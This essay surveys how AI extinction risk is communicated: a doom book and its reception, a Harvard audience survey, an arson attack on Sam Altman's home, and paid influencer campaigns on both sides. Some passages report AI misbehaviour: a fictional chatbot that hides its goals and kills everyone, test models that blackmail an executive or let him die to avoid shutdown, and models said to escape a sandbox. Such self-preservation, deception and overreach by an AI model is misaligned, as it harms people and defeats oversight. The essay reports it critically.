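The British director Nick Holt took another approach in *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which opened at the Tribeca Festival in New York in June 2026. Holt interviews scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who have changed their minds about AI, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton. Experts who change their minds are often persuasive messengers, as the coverage of Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 suggested. But Weitzman (2026), reviewing the film for TheWrap, thought its scariest subject might be the people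 who built AI rather than the technology.

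## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the book and its audience

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the pessimists in *The AI Doc*, which also gave optimists a lot of time. About six months before the film reached cinemas, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which presents only the pessimists' case. "It" is superintelligence, and they mean the rest of the title literally. The Spectator's reviewer warned readers in *The end is nigh* that the title is "neither hyperbole nor metaphor".

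### The argument behind the title

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. Companies train a system until it behaves as they want, but any drives it acquires along the way stay hidden. Their main comparison, as Scott Alexander describes it in *Book Review*, is with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having children, but did so by giving them hunger, lust and a love of status, and people with those drives now use contraception or join monasteries. A company that trains an AI to follow commands could get something equally far from what it intended.

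The book uses the example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep its users chatting. In one version, Mink turns out to prefer artificial chat partners to people. It hides this while its makers can still change it, and once it is powerful enough, it kills everyone and talks to chat partners it has created. The second part of the book is a fictional account of how a takeover might happen, and the third is about how to prevent one.

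The usual objection is that the argument depends on a long chain of assumptions, each of which could fail or take a century to come true. Alexander accepts this as a reasonable answer, but thinks it is hard to arrive at less than a 5% to 10% chance of disaster within ten years. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) presents the matter as much more open than the book's title does.

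### Endorsements, sales and reviews

The British publisher's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb". Soares asked supporters to order early, because advance orders count towards the first week's sales and can lift a book onto the bestseller lists. The book reached The New York Times' list.

People from well outside AI research endorsed the book. The actor Mark Ruffalo called it "a fire alarm ringing with clarity and urgency". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, found it a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, more cautiously recommended it as an account of risks that advanced AI "could pose". His name could reassure readers who distrust film stars, but he did not endorse the claim in the title.

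No sales total appears to be public. Before publication, Alexander expected the book to reach tens of thousands of people, which would be fewer than bought cinema tickets for *The AI Doc*. But readers who finish the book spend hours on its argument, and its authors reached many more people through interviews. Hank Green, a science YouTuber with a very large following, interviewed one of them on his personal channel without payment. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, however, that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

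The book impressed trade reviewers. It received a starred review in Booklist and praise from Kirkus Reviews, according to Wikipedia's article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Publishers Weekly called the book an "urgent clarion call" but noted that it gives very little space to opposing views.

Some of the harshest reviews came from people who follow the subject closely, including several who share the authors' fear. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". A blogger wrote in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he had hoped for a clear account of why experts worry and did not get one. Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent" in *More Was Possible*. She admitted that it was not meant for people like her and that she couldn't guess whether its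 intended readers would find it convincing.

### Whether to say the worst outright

Alexander once asked MIRI why he should donate to it rather than to better-connected groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Its staff think the public is tired of messages polished in focus groups and might turn against AI if somebody stated the danger without hedging. Soares has also argued that if a speaker seems embarrassed to raise extinction, listeners learn that it is an embarrassing thing to believe.

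Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI research group Palisade, reached a similar view by talking to strangers in bars and airports. He told an audience of video creators that technical terms lost people, whereas "I think we might all die" made them ask for more. His experience is evidence that bluntness can start a conversation, although people who see only a book's title can't ask what it means, as those strangers could ask Ladish.

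The first argument for softer wording is accuracy. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95% to 99%, so the title states what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Alexander's own figure is below 25%, so if he used the same title he would be saying something he thinks is probably false. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls the book the best long explanation of the danger, says in his *Book Review* that he would put "probably" before "dies". Honest wording therefore depends on what the speaker believes, and a campaign group that repeats MIRI's certainty without sharing it is misleading its audience.

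It is unclear whether bluntness works. Moderates think that careful language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. Alexander points out that each side believes its own sincere opinion also happens to be the better publicity, which is a reason to distrust both. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in the Seismic Foundation's research the public ranked existential risk last among concerns about AI, but campaigners can't tell from a low ranking whether to speak about extinction more softly or more plainly.

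Alexander's explanation of why people resist the argument may be more useful to campaigners. Most people have heard many predictions of disaster, about overpopulation, falling sperm counts or the death of the bees. They can't investigate them all, so they wait for firmer evidence. This habit usually serves them well, but it can fail, as it did in the weeks before COVID spread from China. He suggests that a persuasive book would spend less time on how AI might go wrong and more on why this warning deserves an exception. The book's title is likely to trigger the habit he describes, because it predicts the end of the world.

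### The survey at Harvard

The best evidence about how an audience responds to the book's argument comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey by Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public book talk at the university. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand and asked, for instance, whether language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

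Attendees answered the same questions anonymously on their phones before and after the event. The main question was close to the AI Impacts question about extinction or a permanent loss of human power, but attendees had to assume that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so "40–60%" became 50%. Kestin and Soares received 129 surveys before the talk and 113 after it, and could match 89 people across the two.

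The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
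| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, rose much further, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%. The ranges exaggerate the change, because the median can only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. If five people answer 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87.5%, the mean and the median are both 50%. If the third person then moves up one range, to 70%, the median rises by 20 points and the mean by four. The mean is the better summary of the Harvard results, because most people there did not change their answer.

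The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the book, and 93% of them agreed with the statement about a global priority before Soares spoke. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. Four of the 89 people in the audience were undergraduates, and half worked outside universities. More than four in five had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments, so the striking result for newcomers rests on 15 people, nine of whom moved up. The result for self-described experts rests on even fewer. In a group of ten, two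 people each dropping one range would produce the four-point fall. Kestin and Soares call the evidence on experts weak.

The study had no control group, which matters less than it would for a survey spread over several weeks. A comparison group at a different talk would have shown whether people raise their estimates simply because they spend an hour thinking about the subject and then answer the same question again. Social pressure is a bigger worry, even in an anonymous poll, because the audience had just listened to a speaker argue for a high number. The speaker was also president of the campaign group and an author of both the study and the book on sale, and his co-author on the study had run the conversation.

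Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known before it. People whom Soares had just impressed might underestimate how much they had known, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they were. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have been unmoved or have left early. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, though the surge of concern after films such as *The Day After* had usually faded within a month.

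The survey still shows that many newcomers who hear an hour of argument, including objections, leave more worried and more confident in their views. It can't measure how the title affects people who don't attend.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. He had struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026).

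Prosecutors say he was carrying kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, reported that the document also referred to "our impending extinction".

A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a partisan attack on the safety movement, says the suspect had recommended the book to others four months earlier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), when reporters asked about the account in April, an FBI official said investigators still had work to do on that material.

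OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the people he calls doomers. NonZero Newsletter quotes him on their "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", and Fortune (2026) reports that he called some of the conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said such ideas "do have consequences". White House adviser Sriram Krishnan blamed the book itself, calling the attack "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'" in a post quoted by The Verge. He got the title slightly wrong, which suggests that it was known well beyond the book's readers.

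Altman's own response was less consistent. He first suggested that a magazine investigation critical of him had led to the attack. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) called this claim unsubstantiated. In the same period he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and accepted that much criticism of his industry came from sincere concern.

### Replies from the authors and safety groups

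Safety groups condemned the attack at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, also had to address the suspect's use of its online forum. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Garry's List says he held six "community roles" in the group. Both could be true, since a Discord role may be only a label on a member's account.

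Soares argued that killing for a cause damages it, because leaders who then support the cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. Critics objected to this kind of reply. The AI Daily Brief cites an anonymous account which said that many safety advocates oppose violence only because it would not work, which is different from not wanting it. Mowshowitz answered in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral "even if it were effective". The practical argument is also worth making, since someone planning an attack has presumably stopped listening to the moral one.

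Yudkowsky does want governments to use force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes a treaty that would confine the expensive chips used for large AI systems to a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and he admits that governments would have to enforce it. He distinguishes this from an individual's attack because people can predict what a law will do and avoid its force by obeying it. Most people accept the same distinction between a tax office and a robber. Calling for such a law is very different from calling for arson, though that doesn't settle whether his treaty is wise.

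### Does the language lead to violence?

The charge of incitement would fail under American law, which treats speech as incitement only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that asks for a treaty meets neither condition. Krishnan and Lehane were making a moral charge, that anyone who tells the public it is about to die should expect somebody to act on the warning.

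Krishnan's word "logical" is too strong. The book's argument leads to a firebombing only if a reader also believes that killing one executive would lower the risk and that it would be right to do it. The first is hard to believe when several companies and countries are building the same technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject the second. Still, a troubled reader may come to believe both on his own. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a safety advocate, shows that people in the movement already knew this. The year before, he had phoned AI companies to warn them about a former leader of the protest group Stop AI, who had disappeared after hinting at violence. He also complains that the taunt "if you really believed it, you'd be bombing AI companies" tends to come from people who don't believe it.

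Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. The document he allegedly wrote makes it likely that others influenced his ideas, but it is much harder to say who. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had first inflamed the debate. If warning of extinction counts as incitement, Altman took part too, since he and other company heads signed the 2023 statement about it.

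AI issues other than extinction have also attracted violence. Days before the attack, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend in AI-related violence at the time. One or two attacks are too few to show whether blunt language makes such attacks more common.

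Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took the most sensible position. He did not think it appropriate to blame the safety community, but said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be "an active, ongoing effort". Campaigners would have to contribute to that effort, but they would not have to hide what they believe.

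### What the courts have heard

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. The U.S. Attorney said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty to those charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

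His lawyers explain the attack differently from Lehane. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Police also looked into whether he had help. Maxwell (2026) reported in June, in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

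At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which in California means treatment instead of prosecution. The defence was not yet asking for it. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his lawyer said he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

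If he was psychotic, what he had read could still have influenced him, because psychotic people often build their fears from ideas around them. But his case would be weak evidence of how other readers respond. As of the July hearing, no court had tested the evidence about his motive, and the law presumes him innocent.

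## Video creators paid to warn about AI or to promote it

Hank Green took no money for his interview about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the campaign group ControlAI did sponsor an episode about AI on his channel SciShow. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the sponsorship and said the episode drew 1.8 million views. By 2026 many creators were taking money to talk about AI, some from groups that fear the technology and some from companies that sell it or those companies' political allies.

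### How the trade works

A sponsor can pay for one video, for a series, or for each click on a link. It can also support a creator's work more generally through a grant or a paid fellowship. Sponsors often hire a marketing agency to find creators, so a creator may never speak to the sponsor. Some sponsors send a script, while others only specify the subject.

The sponsor is paying for the audience's trust. A mother who has followed another mother's account for years will probably be less suspicious of what that creator says about AI than of an advertisement. This only works if the post doesn't look much like an advertisement, so sponsors on either side have a reason to keep their role inconspicuous.

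Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, accept that creators can bring in people whom political campaigns usually leave out. But they worry that viewers mistake a post for grassroots opinion when an opaque industry worth millions of dollars is behind it. In one example, California's campaign regulator investigated posts by influencers who had not disclosed that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor paid them, and closed the case without fines.

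Under US consumer-protection rules, a creator should disclose that a company paid her to recommend a product, but federal election rules generally don't require her to disclose that a political group paid for her opinion.

### Who pays for warnings

Few people watch ControlAI's own videos. One video that it paid a creator to make drew about 200 times as many views as its whole channel did in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI says on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it briefs creators and helps them "produce top-tier educational content". The group has already concluded that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that governments must prohibit it, so a creator who takes its money is working with one side of a dispute.

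Green answered that he exposes his viewers to many views, and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with Bernie Sanders. That is a good defence of his work as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who watches only the sponsored episode.

Paying creators is a change of strategy for the movement, whose wealthy donors had spent about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and governments to take existential risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute started a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The accelerator's application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Over a year, that would average $40,000 for each of 30 projects.

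The institute has also paid for videos featuring ordinary people. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026), in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?"), reports that the institute spent $8 million on advertisements in key states, including one of a mother talking about her child's suicide. A public relations firm, People First, was looking for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos for a campaign called Protect What's Human. Huxiu compares this with the Four Minute Men, 75,000 volunteers who gave short speeches for the American government during the First World War, using material it supplied.

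The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks at a time. About a dozen, including former climate activists and a woman who used to make videos about novels, finished the programme in Berkeley in spring 2026. During the eight weeks, 60% of what they posted had to be about AI's impact on society. They could take any position, and workplace automation counted as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. But the closing event was a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe, and anyone hoping for another grant could tell what the organisers wanted to hear.

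One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly about work. She said about 70% of her audience are women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora, and that they might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI field. The AI risk movement has mostly talked to researchers and officials, so reaching an audience like hers may be more valuable than another million views from people who already watch videos about AI.

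### What a dollar buys

In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to work out which creators give donors the most for their money. Both are in the effective altruism movement, which encourages donors to compare charities by results. They started with viewer-minutes, the total time people spend watching, and calculated this by multiplying a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watch. If a creator didn't supply that share, they assumed a third.

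They then estimate the cost, counting unpaid work at the salary the creator could have earned, and subtract any income from advertising. Finally they multiply the minutes by three scores:

- Audience is 1 for an average human being, and higher for someone with more influence or a useful career ahead of them.
- Fidelity compares how well a video conveys an important message with the average video by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to specialise in AI safety.
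- Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how far the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

If 300,000 people start a ten-minute video that cost $20,000 and watch a third of it on average, they watch a million minutes in total, or 50 per dollar. Multiplying that by scores of 6, 0.5 and 1 would give 150 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels get 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. They compare this with about eight minutes per dollar from promoting a video on YouTube, and ten from paying people the average world wage to watch. A Super Bowl advertisement also gets about eight minutes per dollar, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience.

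Most of these alternatives have no quality adjustment, which greatly affects the comparison. Abramovitch estimated that Miles had spent about $1 million over ten years and earned 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or 32 per dollar, four times as many as advertisements would buy. Multiplying by Miles's combined quality score of 12 raises this to about 380 per dollar, which makes him look almost 50 times as good as advertisements.

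The high score came largely from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at Mox, a San Francisco workspace, and at a social event, to name creators who cover AI safety. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch conceded that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety. The score may suit a donor who wants to recruit researchers, but a campaign that wants to change public opinion has no reason to count one of Miles's viewers as 12 ordinary people.

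Some of the data were also wrong. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI, complained that the estimate for his TikTok videos was ten times too low. With his own figures and quality scores, his result rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. He also noticed that the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast counted all 17 million views on the institute's YouTube channel. About 12 million of those came from three films about slaughterbots and nuclear war, and he estimated that the podcast had closer to one million. Abramovitch agreed that he had counted the whole channel.

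Fundraisers still use estimates like these. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship*, which pitches a three-month programme to train 20 new communicators, promises about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and calls this "attention arbitrage". Abramovitch had warned that he was measuring the average return on past spending, while donors need to know the return on the next dollar. The estimates also favour successful channels, because those are the ones people remember to include, so 20 beginners will probably do worse.

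Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argues for counting what viewers do, which may be a better measure than minutes of attention. His best example is *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, by a fairly unknown channel, Siliconversations. The whole video is devoted to getting viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a response rate of at least 2.5%. Trazzi believes, from talking to the people involved, that a ControlAI collaboration with 1.4 million views produced far fewer emails.

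Trazzi had reason to dislike a ranking that put him near the bottom, but he is right that asking viewers to act matters. His 2.5% figure may be too high, because he counts each email as a separate viewer. ControlAI's users have sent an average of about five messages each. If that was true here, about 400 people wrote, or one for every 200 views. That would still be an excellent result. By comparison, ABC received about one call for every 100,000 viewers right after *The Day After*, though it had not asked for any.

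### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz told the creators in Berkeley that he then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". The video later reached 10 million views.

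In the blackmail test, the researchers gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Huxiu reports the best-known result, a blackmail rate of 96%, along with details that many headlines and short videos left out. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's legitimate options. In ordinary conditions the rate was zero, and nobody had seen the behaviour in real use.

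"Murder" refers to a more extreme test in the same paper. The executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models Anthropic tested would cancel it, though the researchers considered the situation highly improbable. Spartz's word has some basis, because in the scenario a model that cancels the alert chooses to let a man die. But the man did not exist, and anyone who sees only Spartz's title could easily think that an AI had tried to kill a real person.

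By Spartz's account, almost nobody would have watched the video under a duller, more accurate title. This wasn't a controlled test, and YouTube can start recommending an old video for other reasons. He still seems to have drawn a lesson from it, and has since moved from industry news to stories about how AI might take over, which he said appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion".

Spartz had an incentive to choose the word without being paid to, because creators earn more when more people click. A donor who counts viewer-minutes also rewards them for attracting clicks. Abramovitch and Chen placed Spartz's channel among the most cost-effective they studied. Their fidelity score could in principle penalise a misleading title, but each evaluator has to decide by how much, whereas views enter the calculation directly.

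### Team Human

In autumn 2026 a group of very popular creators put their names to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which asks people to sign a two-sentence statement. The statement says that AI is moving faster than people can control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

Together, the creators have more than 300 million subscribers. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, has 83 million, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt has almost 26 million. Many people subscribe to several of the channels, so the number of individual subscribers is smaller. Some are also children, who can't vote but can ask their parents about AI. Preston, who has 18 million subscribers, became known for videos about the game *Minecraft*.

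The reasons the creators give for signing vary a great deal:

- Joseph's Machines cites the AI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked a real company.
- Lindsay Nikole signed "to protect the environment", and also worries about critical thinking and creativity.
- Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation created by AI.

Only the first of these is about losing control of AI, the subject of the statement. A slowdown might help the environment if companies built fewer data centres, but it would do little about misinformation, because today's models can already produce plenty of it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration attracted a similar mix of allies by listing 33 principles, while Team Human did so with a single demand that people can support for almost any reason.

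Like "nuclear freeze", "slow down AI" is short enough for a placard, but the plan behind it is considerably broader. Governments would track the specialised chips used for advanced AI, as they track nuclear material, and set up an international watchdog. The plan also endorses the 2025 call to build no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. Signing the two sentences doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to that prohibition.

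The Center for AI Safety said it would take the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. By early December, neither a total nor a report of a delivery appeared to be public. If one in 1,000 of the 300 million subscribers signed, Team Human would have 300,000 names, about six times as many as the 2025 superintelligence statement had after its first month. A much smaller number would suggest that people who enjoy Rober's building videos don't necessarily act on his political appeals. The form also asks for a postal code so that the organisers can send each signature to the right representative, who may care more about 500 names from the district than about the size of the creators' audience.

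### Build American AI's lifestyle influencers

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. In spring 2026 it was paying for videos through SM4, an influencer marketing agency. The agency invited the journalist Taylor Lorenz to take part, and she wrote about it for WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reprinted long extracts from her article in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

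SM4 offered deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An employee told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to mention China and why beating it is so important. The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. Build American AI then wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle accounts. Their followers would probably distrust a message from a super PAC with ties to Donald Trump's allies.

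The sample wording is a small appeal to fear. The creator says she has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI, and that it could get her children's personal data and take American jobs. It ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Worries about children and jobs are used here to support building AI faster, whereas Joseph Gordon-Levitt used them to argue for controls on AI companies.

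Lorenz found that two mothers with large followings had posted for the campaign. Megan Linke posted a video about how AI helps her stay organised, and said that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson told her 412,000 Instagram followers that "it's important we invest in American AI". Both labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, so a viewer might reasonably have guessed that an app company was paying.

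Such campaigns have much more money behind them than a few $5,000 videos would suggest. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections; the latter spend on elections without disclosing their donors. The total includes donations from Anthropic, which the largest pro-industry super PACs treat as an opponent, so the money isn't all on one side. There is no public figure for how much went to creators or how many people saw the videos.

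### Links on the right

A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, looked at conservative influencers on X. It comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. Philip Dowdell, who wrote it, concluded that more than 80 influencers had "likely" taken money to share articles in at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended Nvidia's chip sales to China, while only three took a cautious or pro-safety line.

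Dowdell found the campaigns by following links. When a reader clicked on one, the browser briefly passed through a tracking address before opening the article. Other evidence connects that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that in its 2023 terms promised creators a fee for each click or sign-up. The tracking address and the terms make it very probable that creators were paid, but they don't prove payment for any one post or identify the client. Urban Legend declined to comment.

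Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them, though one was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser. The author's link to the group is weaker evidence of who paid, because anyone can pay to promote an article that suits them.

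The evidence doesn't show that Build American AI was the client in more of these campaigns, and Urban Legend works for clients who contradict each other. If Build American AI was the client, it was telling left-leaning mothers that AI would protect their children from China while conservative accounts elsewhere defended selling China the chips. A follower of either kind of account would need to know the sponsor to notice the contradiction.

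### Google and Microsoft

Technology companies pay creators far more to promote their products than the political groups do. Google and Microsoft have paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to a CNBC report summarised by Shibu (2026) in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*. A $600,000 deal would fund the Future of Life Institute's accelerator for six months. The figures came from an anonymous source because the contracts are private.

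They are also unusual. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026), a hostile commentary on the same report, mentions Megan Lieu, a business influencer whose largest contracts are normally around $30,000. Her biggest sponsor to date was Anthropic. The company pays creators to recommend its chatbot, while other creators make their living covering its experiments on how chatbots misbehave.

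These campaigns mostly show people using AI for everyday work, and it is clear what product is being sold. Viewers aren't asked to oppose a law, but the campaigns may still have a political effect, since someone who uses AI every day and likes it could be less receptive to talk of a ban. Nobody appears to have measured whether sponsored demonstrations have that effect. Some creators refuse the money, including one who told CNBC he could not support something that would make it harder "for normal people to make a living".

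### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires had caused Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the newsletter writer who later studied the Discord posts of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks's argument and the replies to it.

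Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. By her count, these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk, most of it from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. She concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

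Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". He and Weiss-Blatt could both be right. Hundreds of groups can disagree with each other and write their own material, yet depend on the same few donors and perhaps avoid saying things those donors would dislike. Nobody in the dispute denies that there are only a few donors.

But not all of the $1 billion that Weiss-Blatt counted for work on existential risk went to publicity. Some of it paid for technical research, including at OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the rest went towards persuading elites. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would spend $1.2 million in a year, or about 0.1 percent of that total. The institute's $8 million advertising campaign comes to less than one percent.

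As evidence that the money worked, Sacks compared China, where 83% of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, with the United States, where 39% did. That gap would implicate American donors only if opinion in the two countries had been similar before the donors started spending. The countries also differ in what their newspapers may print, how fast incomes have grown and how much people trust technology companies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to the donations.

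Adelstein's best argument against Sacks's theory was that people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. If donors had manufactured the fear, they would presumably have manufactured the one they cared about. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because groups that fear extinction have since paid for advertisements about a child's suicide and for videos about automation. Donors can now fund messages about jobs or children, but their funding wouldn't explain why people had those worries before the advertisements appeared.

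Adelstein also pointed out that a warning isn't false because rich people agree with it. The case for beating China in AI likewise doesn't become wrong when a super PAC pays a mother in Virginia to make it. Knowing who funds an argument helps the audience understand why they hear it so often and whom to be wary of, but they still have to judge whether it is right.

Some people inside the movement have the opposite complaint to Sacks's. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, thinks many safety advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" and hesitate to propose anything that would really hurt them. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit focused on fairness and civil rights in AI, objects to the money from both camps. She says it has made safety a partisan question for policymakers just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

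### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

In September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, published a video that gave Sacks's side a more specific example. In its title, as Huxiu translates it, she says that someone paid her to tell viewers AI will kill us. But according to Huxiu, a lobbying group offered her a high fee to support the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity, would not reveal who was funding it, and was turned down.

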